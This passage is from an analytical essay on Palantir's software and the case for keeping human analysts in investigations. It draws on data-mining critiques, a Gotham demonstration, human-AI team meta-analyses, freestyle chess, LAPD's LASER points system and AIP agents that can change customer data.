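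The better objection, which Jonas and Harper also made, is that Asher chose his criteria in hindsight, knowing who had carried out the attacks and how. His list shows that a program can describe a past attack, but it doesn't show that the same program would have found the hijackers in August 2001 or would find people planning another attack.

At a Senate hearing in January 2007, K.A. Taipale (2007) disputed the Cato paper's conclusion, arguing that counterterrorism needed predictive tools. One possible defence of such tools is that a second program could check the people flagged by the first. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would cut the number of innocent people flagged from three million to 30,000. But the mistakes would probably be related, because two programs that draw on the same records will tend to flag the same innocent people for unusual travel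 or bank transfers. The state would also still have to collect data on everyone to run the first program. In his testimony for the same hearing, Harper (2007) objected that such searches would expose law-abiding people to investigation for lawful behaviour.

Jonas and Harper recommended subject-based analysis, which starts from known suspects and traces their links to other people. By late August 2001 the FBI was looking for two men with known connections to al-Qaeda, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. It assigned the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and gave him 30 days to open a case. Both men had California driving licences in their real names, and al-Hazmi was in the San Diego phone book. Other hijackers shared flats, phone numbers and credit cards. One had booked his ticket using the frequent-flyer number of Mohamed Atta, another hijacker.

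An investigator who started with the two names could therefore have found several of the others, though Jonas and Harper admitted that this was easy to say afterwards. They concluded that agencies needed to be able to find and combine information about specific suspects efficiently, which is roughly what Palantir was building software to do. Jonas ran the science side of an IBM group that sold software for analysing identities, so he presumably had some commercial interest in the conclusion.

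The last row of the table shows why following links works better. Among people connected to known suspects, the base rate may be as high as it is for fraudulent payments, so the same program is useful again. But 2,900 of the 3,000 plotters are outside that group, and a search that starts with known suspects will never reach them. Links also multiply quickly. If everyone has 50 contacts, two suspects lead to 100 people, then 5,000, then 250,000, ignoring overlaps. By the third step, most of the advantage is gone. Somebody has to decide which links to follow and when to stop, and Palantir gave that job to the analyst.

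### An analyst's session, step by step

The fullest public description of someone using the software dates from 2013, so the version described may differ from what the first customers saw. Udekwu describes a conference demonstration in which a Palantir engineer worked through a human trafficking investigation for the US Department of Homeland Security. The case was real, but the company had changed the data to protect people's privacy.

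The investigation starts when a bank sends an alert with a spreadsheet of transactions. The bank has therefore already picked the case, quite possibly using its own monitoring software.

The engineer imports the spreadsheet, and the software turns its rows into objects and links. Each sender and recipient becomes a person on the graph, and each payment becomes a line between two people. Every object has a type, such as person, event or document, and properties such as a name or an address. Each customer organisation defines its own set of types, which Palantir calls an ontology. Once the bank's customers and the agency's suspects are both objects of the type "person", the software can compare them, the kind of work Licklider had spent hours doing by hand.

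Next the engineer looks for a pattern by switching on an animation in which a red ball travels along each line, with larger balls for larger sums. She says that money doesn't generally flow in such a structured way, and suspects that a group is organising the payments. The software has drawn the payments but hasn't scored them or marked any as suspicious.

She then tests the idea by asking whether any of the names or addresses also appear in the agency's own databases, and the software compares the records and returns the matches. The "search around" command finds the people, events and documents linked to the object she has selected and adds them to the graph. She drags a person from the graph onto a map and asks for all tip-line reports from within a certain distance of that person's address.

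The investigators now need more data. The engineer explains that they would subpoena one person's phone records, and she adds a colleague's work on those records to her graph. Two of the numbers belong to people already on the graph, and the calls took place on Mondays between 10 and 11 a.m. She concludes that two of the women may be trafficking victims who were calling their handlers about payments.

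An analyst also has to delete objects that no longer seem relevant, and she can rearrange the rest and add colours and tags. The software redraws the graph after each change and lets colleagues add to it. The finished graph is both her working notes and her record of the case. It shows colleagues the links she kept, but they may have to look elsewhere to find out what she deleted and why, and the deleted objects could include the evidence for an innocent explanation.

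The same routine works for different cases. MIT Technology Review described a bank that bought the software to find employees who were stealing or leaking information. Its investigators looked at when and where people had badged into buildings and what they had done on the company's network.

### Friction between the question and the answer

Palantir's engineers thought that this kind of work depended above all on reducing friction. In a 2007 post quoted by Udekwu, Gesher described the goal as "conceptual analysis at the speed of thought". In a March 2010 post, he turned the idea into a formula after reading Garry Kasparov on freestyle chess, in which people and computers play as teams. It relates what a person and a computer can work out together to the person's intellectual ability, the computer's power and the friction between them. Friction is a number usually between zero and one, like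 the coefficient of friction in physics.

The formula works better as a metaphor than as mathematics, because nobody has a unit for intellectual ability that would fit into it. The point behind it is still reasonable. If an analyst has to write to a database administrator and wait days for every answer, a computer that is twice as fast will hardly help her, but a better way to query the data might.

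In one of Palantir's talks, the speaker described analysts who wanted to know how the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would have performed if it had weighted its shares differently. They built several hypothetical versions and compared them with the real index. The speaker said that this took about five minutes in Palantir and would take three days on other platforms then in use on Wall Street, and that faster computers were not the reason. That would make the work nearly 300 times faster, assuming eight-hour working days, but the company chose the task and supplied the figures.

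Such a large difference in speed changes the questions people ask. An analyst who must wait three days for an answer will mostly test ideas she already believes in, but if each answer takes five minutes, she can also try ideas that are unlikely to be right. Licklider had noticed the same effect in his own choice of problems.

When analysts can ask questions quickly, they can also fool themselves more easily. Suppose each way of reweighting the index has a 5 per cent chance of looking impressive by luck. If an analyst tries 40 unrelated ones in an afternoon, the chance that at least one looks impressive by luck is 87 per cent. An investigator who keeps searching around a suspect until something turns up runs the same risk. Fast querying is therefore safest when the analyst keeps count of the ideas that failed.

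Udekwu criticizes the use of a single number for friction because it hides differences in kind. Two programs can be equally quick and still present a problem so differently that their users reach different conclusions. He also argues that the points where dissimilar parts of a system meet can be productive, because an interruption gives people a chance to notice something new.

Some delays also exist for a reason. In the trafficking demonstration, the Homeland Security official praised a mobile version of the software that let agents, supervisors and prosecutors share evidence quickly and reach judges sooner about warrants. Udekwu points out that this shortens the time between the police thinking of an action and carrying it out. Gesher's formula counts an hour a judge spends reading a warrant application as friction, just like an hour spent waiting for a slow database, even though the judge's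 review is the reason for requiring a warrant.

### Whether the insight belongs to the analyst

Palantir's engineers have consistently said that the insight comes from the person. Udekwu argues instead that the graph, the database and the analyst produce it together, and that the software's designers have shaped what the analyst can think before she starts using it.

He argues that because a graph shows direct ties between individuals, a person with many lines looks important. History, poverty and the power of large institutions don't appear as lines, so they are easy to forget. He also argues that an analyst chooses an explanation, such as a trafficking network or a terrorist cell, from a catalogue her agency already has, rather than simply discovering what kind of group she is looking at. Her conclusion is a plausible account of the data, but other accounts may fit equally well.

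The trafficking demonstration supports him up to a point. The engineer noticed that the payments were organised because the software had drawn them as a network, and she might never have seen this in the spreadsheet. But she supplied the judgment that organised payments are suspicious, and that judgment could easily be wrong. The workers at a cleaning agency might send part of their wages home through one trusted colleague and phone on Monday mornings to ask about the week's shifts. Their payments and calls could produce much the same picture. The graph wouldn't show that they worked for the agency unless somebody had put that information into a database. The analyst would see a pattern that looked criminal and would have to think of the innocent explanation herself.

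Udekwu's evidence is limited. He worked from public demonstrations, patents and blog posts, and a demonstration is a poor guide to how analysts think. The engineer knew how the case would end, so nearly every search she made found something useful. Analysts at work can phone a colleague who knows the neighbourhood, and many will know that a graph is incomplete. Other formats also restrict what people see. A spreadsheet doesn't show networks, and a paper file shows little beyond its own contents. Customers can also add new types of object to the ontology, such as employers.

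A fair test would give two groups of analysts the same cases, many involving innocent people, have one group use graphs and the other tables, and count the false accusations. Udekwu's claim that the interface shapes thought is believable, but he doesn't cite an experiment of this kind, so the size of the effect is unknown. The company's claim is also too broad. In the demonstration, the person did supply the hypothesis and the judgment, but she formed them from facts that the software had selected and arranged, using categories that other people had defined.

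### Early Gotham on the four functions

If the 2013 demonstration is a fair guide to the earlier versions, Gotham automated less than PayPal's system had. Palantir's engineers installed the software on the customer's machines and connected it to the customer's existing databases, but Palantir did not collect data itself. The analyst decided what to ask for, and the software then gathered it largely automatically. At PayPal, a program had chosen the starting point and made the first trace.

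The analyst led the work. The software compared records, found links and drew the graph, and the analyst worked out what it meant. How the software compares records can decide a case. If a father and son have the same name and address and the system treats them as one person, the father's history is attached to the son. The analyst sees a single icon on the graph, with no sign that it represents two people.

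People made almost all the choices. In the demonstration, the software did not rank suspects or recommend whom to investigate, and the engineer herself decided that the next step was a subpoena. In this respect, the word "augmentation" fit early Gotham better than PayPal's fraud system, which had used software to choose what to do about every ordinary payment.

PayPal's system could freeze an account, but Gotham left it to agents, courts and soldiers to act on what the analyst found. Lonsdale credits the software with helping counterterrorism experts and special forces to "neutralize thousands of adversaries" and with preventing dozens of attacks, but he gives no cases that an outsider could check. In written answers after the Senate hearing, Harper (2007) made a similar point about government data mining in general, writing that the programmes were so secret that it was hard to tell which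 of them used it, let alone whether it worked. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. A PayPal customer whose money was on hold knew about it and could complain, whereas someone whom an analyst has wrongly linked to a terrorist may never learn of the link.

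## Palantir's arguments for keeping the analyst, tested against evidence

Palantir's founders and engineers gave four main arguments for leaving so much of an investigation to a person. Gesher argued that algorithms fail when an opponent changes tactics, and Cohen argued that computers cannot frame a problem. Thiel thought people and computers were good at different things. Sankar often cited a 2005 chess tournament that two amateurs won with the help of ordinary computers. All four men were describing what people and computers could do in the early 2010s, so later evidence can support or weaken their arguments.

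### Opponents who change their behaviour

Gesher told MIT Technology Review that automated decision making "works great. Except when the adversary is changing." A program trained on past fraud recognises payments that resemble past fraud. An adaptive adversary, who changes behaviour once a detection method starts to work, will stop making such payments, and the program will miss the new ones. On this argument, people should do the searching if they can notice behaviour that nobody has seen before.

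Sankar gave a fuller version of this argument in his 2012 TED talk, *The Rise of Human-Computer Cooperation*. He extended it from fraud to terrorism, saying that there was no "Find Terrorist" button and that people detect new patterns and behaviours that computers do not. He added that data mining becomes less effective as an agency combines more kinds of data. He credited the discovery of Osama bin Laden to dedicated people working with various technologies, not to artificial intelligence.

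The first half of this argument is sound, and PayPal's trouble with thieves who tested its rules supports it. The claim about people has less evidence. Neither Gesher nor Sankar cited a comparison of people and programs facing the same new tactic. The bin Laden case shows that analysts can succeed, but not how often they miss something new, because most misses never come to light.

Sankar also went too far in saying that computers don't detect novelty. A program can flag a payment for being unlike other payments without having seen that type of fraud before. But most unusual behaviour is innocent, as Jonas and Harper pointed out. A person may be better at sorting the flagged cases because she can use knowledge from outside the database or phone the customer.

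Programs can also learn the new tactic eventually, so an analyst's value depends largely on how much sooner she spots it. Suppose thieves start a scheme that costs a payment company $20,000 a day, and the charge-backs the program needs to learn about it take 45 days to arrive. The company loses $900,000 before the program can learn anything. An investigator who spots the scheme after five days limits the loss to $100,000. That saves $800,000, but once the company has retrained the program, it can handle that scheme without her. Gesher's argument therefore supports keeping some people on the lookout for new schemes much more than it supports having a person decide every suspicious case.

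*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI systems, briefly describes the nearest thing to an experimental test, a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues. The study used three difficult tasks and examples that differed from the AI system's training data. By Gesher's reasoning, a person should help most under these conditions, but the teams did not outperform the AI system alone. The study doesn't refute Gesher, because unfamiliar examples are a milder problem than an opponent who studies a system and exploits whatever it misses. It does suggest that unfamiliarity alone isn't enough to give people an advantage.

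### Problems that nobody has defined

Cohen did research on artificial intelligence with Andrew Ng at Stanford and came away thinking it was "more 'A' than it is 'I'". He admired the models but thought they suited only problems with a well-defined structure. In his 2013 talk, he divided human activity into what people can define precisely and everything else. For example, whether he is hungry has a yes or no answer, but any number for how hungry he feels is an approximation.

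Cohen expected computers to do as much as they could of the work that can be described precisely. The rest would remain with people, for two reasons. Before anyone can describe a problem to a computer, they have to choose a framing, which means deciding what the problem is and which facts matter. Cohen also thought that nobody can write an algorithm for something that can't be described precisely.

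A student asked whether the line between tasks for computers and tasks for people was itself imprecise, and Cohen admitted that this was a difficulty. He had defined the tasks for people only as those that could not be described precisely, so any task that somebody managed to describe precisely would move to the computers. He also said that the line was constantly moving, and he spoke of what people alone could do "at least for now". This definition makes the claim very hard to disprove, and it gives no way to predict which tasks will stay with people.

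Another assumption behind the argument is that somebody must define a task before a computer can do it. With machine learning, people can supply examples instead, and training adjusts the system until its answers fit them. The system may then do something that none of its builders could have defined. Language models write good summaries, for instance, although nobody has precisely defined what makes a summary good.

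Another audience member asked about natural language processing, the use of computers to handle ordinary speech and writing. Cohen expected it to remain a tool, much like Google's search engine, with no connection to what its users were trying to achieve. He doubted that translation software would ever capture both the subtleties of grammar and the meaning. He expected more from "brute force", such as supplying many synonyms for a phrase and leaving a "smart human mind" to work out the rest from context.

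He was right to bet on brute force, since today's language models learn from enormous amounts of text rather than hand-written grammar. But he greatly underestimated how far it would go. As early as January 2023, a philosopher writing in Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines?* (2023) asked ChatGPT to criticise a theory of practical knowledge and thought the answer deserved about a B.

By 2026, language models could do most of the work of a scientific review. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used them to collect experiments on how well people work with generative AI. One model read the titles and abstracts of 15,495 records and kept 2,403. Another looked for the full papers, read them, accepted 420 and extracted 1,955 results. A model from a different developer then rechecked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90 per cent of the first model's decisions and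 found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes among the extracted results. These checks and the researchers' own were small, and different models can make the same mistake. Still, deciding whether a paper describes the right kind of experiment requires understanding it in context, which Cohen had left to the human reader.

His point about framing has held up better. In the same project, the researchers chose the question, the criteria for accepting a study and the features to record before the models began. This division of labor is close to the one Licklider proposed. But it shows only how three researchers chose to work. Current language models can also propose several ways to frame a vague problem, and it is hard to test whether their proposals are as good as an expert's because there is no correct answer to compare them with.

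Sankar's TED talk included a good example of framing. In October 2007, American and coalition forces raided an al-Qaeda safe house in Sinjar, Iraq, and found forms that some 700 foreign fighters had filled in when they joined. Researchers learned from the forms that 20 per cent of the fighters were Libyan, compared with 3 per cent in earlier statistics. They also used the forms to study the smugglers who brought the fighters through Syria, and noticed that the smugglers charged Saudis much more than Libyans. Al-Qaeda might otherwise have received that money, so it might turn on its smugglers if it found out. Somebody had to think of using personnel records to study smugglers' prices. Much of the other work was scanning and translating Arabic documents, which software now does far better than it did then.

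Some framing also depends on what people want. After the Haiti earthquake of January 2010, relief workers had to decide which camps to move before they flooded. Sankar said software had cut this work from 40 people over three months to three people over 40 hours. He described the goal as ranking the camps by "priority need". Suppose one camp has 10,000 people and a 10 per cent chance of flooding, and another has 1,500 people and a 60 per cent chance. Moving the larger camp would spare 1,000 people from a flood on average, against 900 for the smaller one. But people in the smaller camp are six times as likely to be flooded, and moving them would take far fewer trucks. A program can calculate all of this, but which camp should come first depends on what the relief workers mean by need. Better language models do little to weaken this part of Cohen's argument, because it is more about whose goals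 should count than about whether people or machines are cleverer.

### Different strengths

In *Zero to One*, Thiel argued that computers complement people rather than replace them. People can plan and make decisions in complicated situations, but they are bad at making sense of large amounts of data. Computers process data well, but are bad at judgments that people find easy. A team that gives each the work it does best should therefore do better than either alone. Levchin's division between pattern recognition and data processing rested on the same idea.

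The conclusion also depends on the team knowing which member to trust with each part of the work, or which to believe when they disagree. If the team often gets this wrong, it can do worse than its better member would alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested the conclusion by pooling 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to measure people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, the AI gave input and the person made the final decision, much as in Thiel's account of PayPal.

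The experiments used different measures, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A g of −0.23 means the teams' average was 0.23 standard deviations below the score they were compared with. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Comparison in the 2024 review | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
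|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI system was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

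On average, people did better with an AI system than without one, which supports calling this "augmentation". But the teams did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Teams may have gained in creative tasks such as writing, but there were only 34 such results and the confidence interval includes zero.

Whether people or the AI system did better alone made the largest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by one group that used the same set-up for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI system 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. When identifying birds, the AI system was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the team 90 per cent. For every 100 birds, the participants must have corrected at least 17 of the AI system's 27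 mistakes. For every 100 hotel reviews, the team made four more mistakes than the AI system alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. If they are right, the complementarity that Thiel described is most useful while the person is still better at the task than the software. Improving the software makes the team better at first, but the person may eventually make the team's results worse.

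Later work has mostly confirmed the 2024 result. *Confirmation bias* points out that, within that result, the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction. The 2026 review, which covered only generative AI and almost entirely different experiments, does not suggest that newer AI systems are becoming better partners. It put teams at −0.35 against the better of the person or the AI working alone, or −0.20 after the researchers removed unusual experiments. Against people alone, the teams again did better, by 0.53. Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so only those could contribute to the first comparison. The same three researchers wrote both reviews, so an independent one would add more confidence.

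In 2024 only three experiments had assigned separate parts of a task to people and machines in advance, too few to support a conclusion. The 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams with some division of labour did better, both against people alone and against the better of person or machine. They treat this as an idea for future experiments. They had tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

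In most of the decision tasks in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, the person and the AI system each gave a complete answer to the same question. In the trafficking demonstration at Palantir's conference, the software found links and the engineer judged what they meant, and neither could have done the whole investigation alone. Vaccaro and colleagues left out tasks of this sort because there is no solo performance to compare with the team's. Their negative average is therefore weak evidence against early Gotham. It would be stronger evidence against a product that gave the analyst a finished assessment of a suspect to confirm.

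Average accuracy can also mislead because it gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose a program working alone makes 27 minor mistakes that cost $1,000 each and one disastrous mistake that costs $100,000. A reviewer catches the disastrous mistake but raises the number of minor ones to 40. Together they make 40 mistakes instead of 28, but the total cost falls from $127,000 to $40,000. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that this could justify including a person in decisions such as bail or medical diagnosis. There would still need to be evidence that reviewers catch the disastrous mistakes.

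### The freestyle chess tournament

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, wanted to see what would happen if people and computers played on the same side. In 1998 he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a match where each player had a PC. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalled that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With computers, they drew 3–3 because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

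In 2005, the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. The entrants included Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, and several strong grandmasters with several computers each. Two amateurs with three ordinary PCs won. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably in his view, to a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

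Sankar used this result in his TED talk to argue that how people and machines work together matters more than the power of either. He described Kasparov's "process" as a by-product of friction and said that minimising friction "turns out to be the decisive variable".

According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen of New Hampshire won the tournament with ratings of 1685 and 1398, roughly 1,000 points below some of their opponents. In the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a highly rated colleague by 2.5 to 1.5. Some people suspected Kasparov of secretly helping them, which he denied.

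Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked about three possible moves, based on their own experience or on agreement among their chess programs, and each analysed different continuations. When one found something promising, they examined it together and compared the programs' evaluations. They knew how each program tended to judge certain types of position, and they looked for consequences too far ahead for the programs to calculate.

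They had also prepared their openings thoroughly. In the final, Dobrov surprised them with his choice of defence. When it came up again in the third game, they switched to a line Stephen had tested in hundreds of games on Playchess. By the sixteenth move they had gained time on the clock, and they thought Dobrov might already be lost in practice. Later, almost every program recommended the same pawn move, but they moved their queen instead to make Dobrov's plan harder. They won that game and drew the other three.

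"Weak human" is misleading because Cramton and Stephen's ratings measured how well they played without help. They were experts in chess programs and openings, and freestyle chess rewarded that expertise. The final was also decided by one win in four games, which is little evidence for a general rule.

Their account supports Kasparov's point about process better than Sankar's point about friction. It doesn't suggest that their PCs were unusually easy to use. They spent extra time comparing programs and arguing with each other, and said the short time limit was one of their difficulties. Hydra, playing alone, had no friction between person and machine. In this case, the better process probably involved more work between the question and the answer.

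Human-computer teams stayed competitive for several years. In June 2007, a 32-processor machine playing alone came first among 112 participants in the main event of the sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). But it came only sixth in the final. A team led by Vasik Rajlich, who had written one of the strongest chess programs, won the tournament (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

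*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 analysis of these tournaments, compared the moves of teams and computers with those of a newer program. Teams from 2005 to 2008 had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the newer program's moves. But they did slightly worse than the computers on measures of how serious their errors were, so whether the teams played better chess depended on the measure.

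By 2014 the human advantage was small. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reported on a chess tournament with 30 participants after 18 of its 29 rounds. In games between human-computer teams and programs playing alone, the teams had scored 53.5 points and the programs 42.5, with 59 of the 96 games drawn. The teams had played White, which moves first, more often. They scored about 65 per cent with White and 44 per cent with Black, so with equal colours they would have scored roughly 54 per cent. Most of their advantage came from preparing openings. One private program on powerful hardware had an even score against them. People made some good strategic choices, but also made operating mistakes and used up time.

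The advantage appears to have shrunk further since then. *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, states that programs have for years been too strong for human help to make sense. It adds that choosing which program to trust in a given position became useful again once programs differed more in how they worked, but that another program now makes the choice. The post gives no tournament results to support this. By contrast, ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* maintains that people still contribute to research on openings in games played over long periods, though the article also promotes a database of such games. The trend is clear enough, but it is uncertain when human help stopped mattering in fast games.

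Another of Sankar's examples has dated in a similar way. He praised Foldit, a computer game in which amateurs rearranged protein models, and said they beat supercomputers half the time. In 2022 DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, released structures for nearly all catalogued proteins, which its AlphaFold program had predicted without any players.

Chess may be a poor guide to how long people will remain useful in investigations. Both players see the whole board, and the rules determine every legal move, so a program can examine an opponent's replies even if nobody has ever played them. An analyst looking for smugglers lacks some of the facts and has no complete list of what the smugglers might do. Her advantage could therefore last longer than a chess player's. But if investigations differ that much from chess, the amateurs' victory is also weak evidence for how to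 run an investigation.

### Accuracy and accountability

Most of these arguments are about accuracy, in the broad sense that keeping a person leads to better results. Whether this is true depends on the people, machines and tasks involved, and it can stop being true within a few years, as happened in chess. Licklider expected this when he described symbiosis as an interim arrangement.

A different argument is that somebody must answer for the decision. If the state puts a person under surveillance or a bank closes a customer's account, the person affected may be owed a reason from someone who can be questioned and, if necessary, punished. This argument doesn't require the decision-maker to be more accurate than a machine. *Leave it to the Machines?* makes a related point by distinguishing tasks that are especially valuable for people to do from tasks that computers can't do. Computers used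 to be unable to do most tasks of the first kind, which made the two categories easy to confuse, but there is no reason to expect them to keep overlapping.

The experiment with hotel reviews shows how accountability may reduce accuracy. If a website used the AI system to remove fake reviews, it would make 27 mistakes in every 100 decisions with the AI alone and 31 with a person making the final decision. A website that employs the person only for accuracy should stop, but one that employs her so that hotel owners can challenge somebody who looked at their case may reasonably accept the four extra mistakes. Some hotel owners would suffer from those mistakes, so the benefit has to justify the harm, which is easier to argue for a prison sentence than for a hotel review.

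One objection is that accountability doesn't require a person to decide each case. A manager could approve the program, set its threshold and accept responsibility for everything it does, as company directors already do for products they never inspect. This would often be enough for someone seeking compensation, but it works less well for someone who wants to know why the program singled her out, since the manager may know only that it is right 73 per cent of the time. A person who examined the case can explain the decision, but can do so honestly only if they had the relevant facts and could have decided differently, so a signature at the end of the process would not be enough.

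The test a system must pass also depends on the designer's reason for keeping the analyst. Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety sometimes rules out full automation. In those cases, the useful comparison is between people with the machine's help and people without it. The human-machine teams did well on that comparison in both reviews.

Palantir's early arguments for keeping the analyst were mainly about accuracy. Gesher said algorithms miss new tactics, Cohen said they can't frame problems, and Thiel said they lack human judgment. Sankar said in his TED talk that privacy and civil liberties were fundamentally important and that nobody should sweep them aside, but he didn't give them as a reason for having a person decide. When a student asked Cohen whether Palantir might be culpable if foreign governments used its software in domestic conflicts, he replied that the moral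 aspects mattered more than the legal ones. He was talking about the company's mission and did not discuss what an analyst should be accountable for.

John Grant's 2013 blog post, with its reference to "individual responsibility", is the main exception.

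## How scores, language models and agents entered Palantir's products

Grant, who worked on civil liberties at Palantir, published the post, *Datafication and You*, on 25 October 2013. Udekwu also quotes Grant's promise that the company's engineering would "augment sound decision making rather than artificially shifting or displacing what already works". A speaker in a company video from the same year said that no algorithm "replaces human intuition".

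Grant's standard is stricter than the speaker's, because software can take over part of a decision without replacing the person who makes it. Suppose a detective used to choose whom to watch based on what she knew about a neighbourhood, and now works down a list of names ranked by a formula. She still makes every choice, but the ranking largely determines whom she picks. Police in Los Angeles were already using Palantir's software alongside a list like this when Grant wrote his post.

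### Points for people in Los Angeles

The sociologist Sarah Brayne spent two and a half years observing and interviewing officers and civilian staff of the Los Angeles Police Department. In *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), she described Operation LASER, a programme that began in 2011 and ranked people the department thought likely to commit violent crimes. A person received five points each for a violent criminal record, gang membership, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. Each contact with the police added one point.

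Officers recorded these contacts on cards when they stopped people, even if they made no arrest. Analysts used Palantir's software to search the cards together with arrest records and other data. They prepared bulletins with a photograph, description and history of each of the people with the most points, to show patrol officers whom to look for. The police and their consultants had chosen the weights, and an analyst could have added up the points by hand. Palantir's software mainly brought the records together.

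Brayne noticed that a high score could lead to police stops that raised it further. For example, a man on parole whom the police had listed as a gang member would have 10 points, while another parolee with a violent record and a handgun arrest would have 15. If officers stopped the first man six times over a summer, his score would rise to 16 and he would outrank the second, even if he had done nothing wrong in the meantime. His higher rank would then give officers a reason to stop him again.

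Karp has rejected the label "predictive policing" for such uses of Gotham, arguing that Gotham is an analytical tool that requires human judgment. People made judgments at every stage of LASER. An officer decided whom to stop, an analyst decided whom to prepare a bulletin on, and another officer decided what to do with it. By Grant's standard, however, the points had shifted the decision about whom the police should look for.

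The points may still have been better than what they replaced. Detectives have always kept informal lists of suspects, based on hunches that nobody can audit. Because LASER had written criteria, the department's inspector general could check how officers applied them, and found that they did so inconsistently. The department ended the programme in 2019.

### Three ways to attack a tank

Palantir's prospectus for its 2020 stock market listing still described Gotham as software that helps users find patterns hidden in their data. In a letter to investors in the same document, Karp wrote that Silicon Valley's engineers may know more than most people about software, but know no more than others about how society should be organised or what justice requires. On this view, elected governments should make the important decisions because software companies have no right to. His argument does not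 address how much of a decision a government should leave to software.

Palantir introduced AIP in April 2023 with a video of a fictional military operation. An operator monitoring Eastern Europe receives an alert that enemy equipment is gathering about 30 kilometres from friendly forces. The operator asks a language model what the unit might be, and it suggests an armoured attack battalion. Closer pictures from a drone show a tank. The operator asks for three courses of action against it, and the model lists an air strike, long-range artillery and a ground team with anti-tank missiles. The operator sends these to a commander, who chooses the ground team. The model then helps plan a route and jam the enemy's communications.

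A person starts nearly every step in the video, as Licklider had wanted. But the model gives a probable answer and then writes the list of actions from which the commander chooses, whereas early Gotham returned records and analysts worked out what they meant.

All three options are attacks because the operator asked for ways to attack. The operator could instead have asked about moving the friendly forces back or waiting to see whether the tank was on an exercise. A human therefore still framed the question, but the model chose which three attacks to suggest. If it had overlooked a safer one, the commander would have had to think of it without the model's help. A promotional video can't show how often the model would miss a safer attack, and Palantir presumably picked a case in which the answers were good.

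### How an AIP agent changes data

The operator in the video received text suggestions. An agent in AIP can also change the customer's data, and thereby its operations. For example, a manufacturer's supplier might be nine days late with a shipment of valves.

An employee builds the agent by selecting a language model, writing instructions, and choosing which types of object the agent can read and which tools it can use. One of these tools runs actions. In Palantir's software, an action is a change that the customer has defined in advance, such as moving an order to another supplier. The definition includes rules about who may make the change and what information it needs.

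A planner then asks the agent which orders the delay will affect. The model turns the question into a search, and the software returns the orders the planner has permission to see. The model compares them with the stock in the warehouse and finds that one order can't wait. It selects the action for moving an order and fills in the order number, the new supplier and the delivery date.

The builder can set the action to "Manual" or "Automatic", according to a reply to AryanThadani02's question *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?* on Palantir's community forum. In manual mode, the planner sees the completed form and has to confirm it before the data change. In automatic mode, the agent makes the change itself if it meets the action's rules. The change can also trigger a message to another system, so an edit to the database may place a real order.

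An agent can also start work without a request from a planner. A customer can set it to run a task on a schedule or whenever certain data change, and can choose whether the results take effect immediately or wait in a queue for review.

The person who builds the agent therefore makes an important decision that the planner may never see. As with the spam filter that needs approval to move a message, the manual setting gives the planner a veto but leaves the earlier steps to the model. To change those steps, the builder would have to design the agent differently, for example to list the affected orders and available suppliers and let the planner match them.

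Customers will be tempted to switch the other way. If the planner confirms 400 changes in a month and refuses none, her manager may conclude that nobody needs to confirm them. But the record would look the same whether the model had made no mistakes or the planner had stopped reading the forms. The manager could find out which by having someone recheck a sample of the orders. Even then, automatic changes make more sense for an order the company can cancel the next day than for a decision it can't reverse.

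### From augmenting people to automating work

In Palantir's early statements, only people used its tools. Since AIP's launch, the company's annual reports have described AIP as turning an organisation's actions and processes into tools for both people and language-model agents.

Karp and his Palantir colleague Nicholas Zamiska wrote *The Technological Republic* (2025) mainly about the software industry's duty to the state. They argued that other countries will build AI weapons whatever America does, so the question is who builds them and for what purpose. Cohen and Gesher had argued for human analysts by pointing to what computers could not do. Karp and Zamiska's case for Palantir's work doesn't depend on those limits and would become stronger if computers improved.

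The older language has survived best in what executives say about jobs. Sankar still argues that AI will make American workers far more productive instead of redundant. But Karp told CNBC in August 2025 that he wanted to increase Palantir's revenue tenfold while cutting its staff from 4,100 to 3,600. This would augment the remaining employees, raising revenue per employee more than elevenfold, but it would also eliminate 500 jobs.

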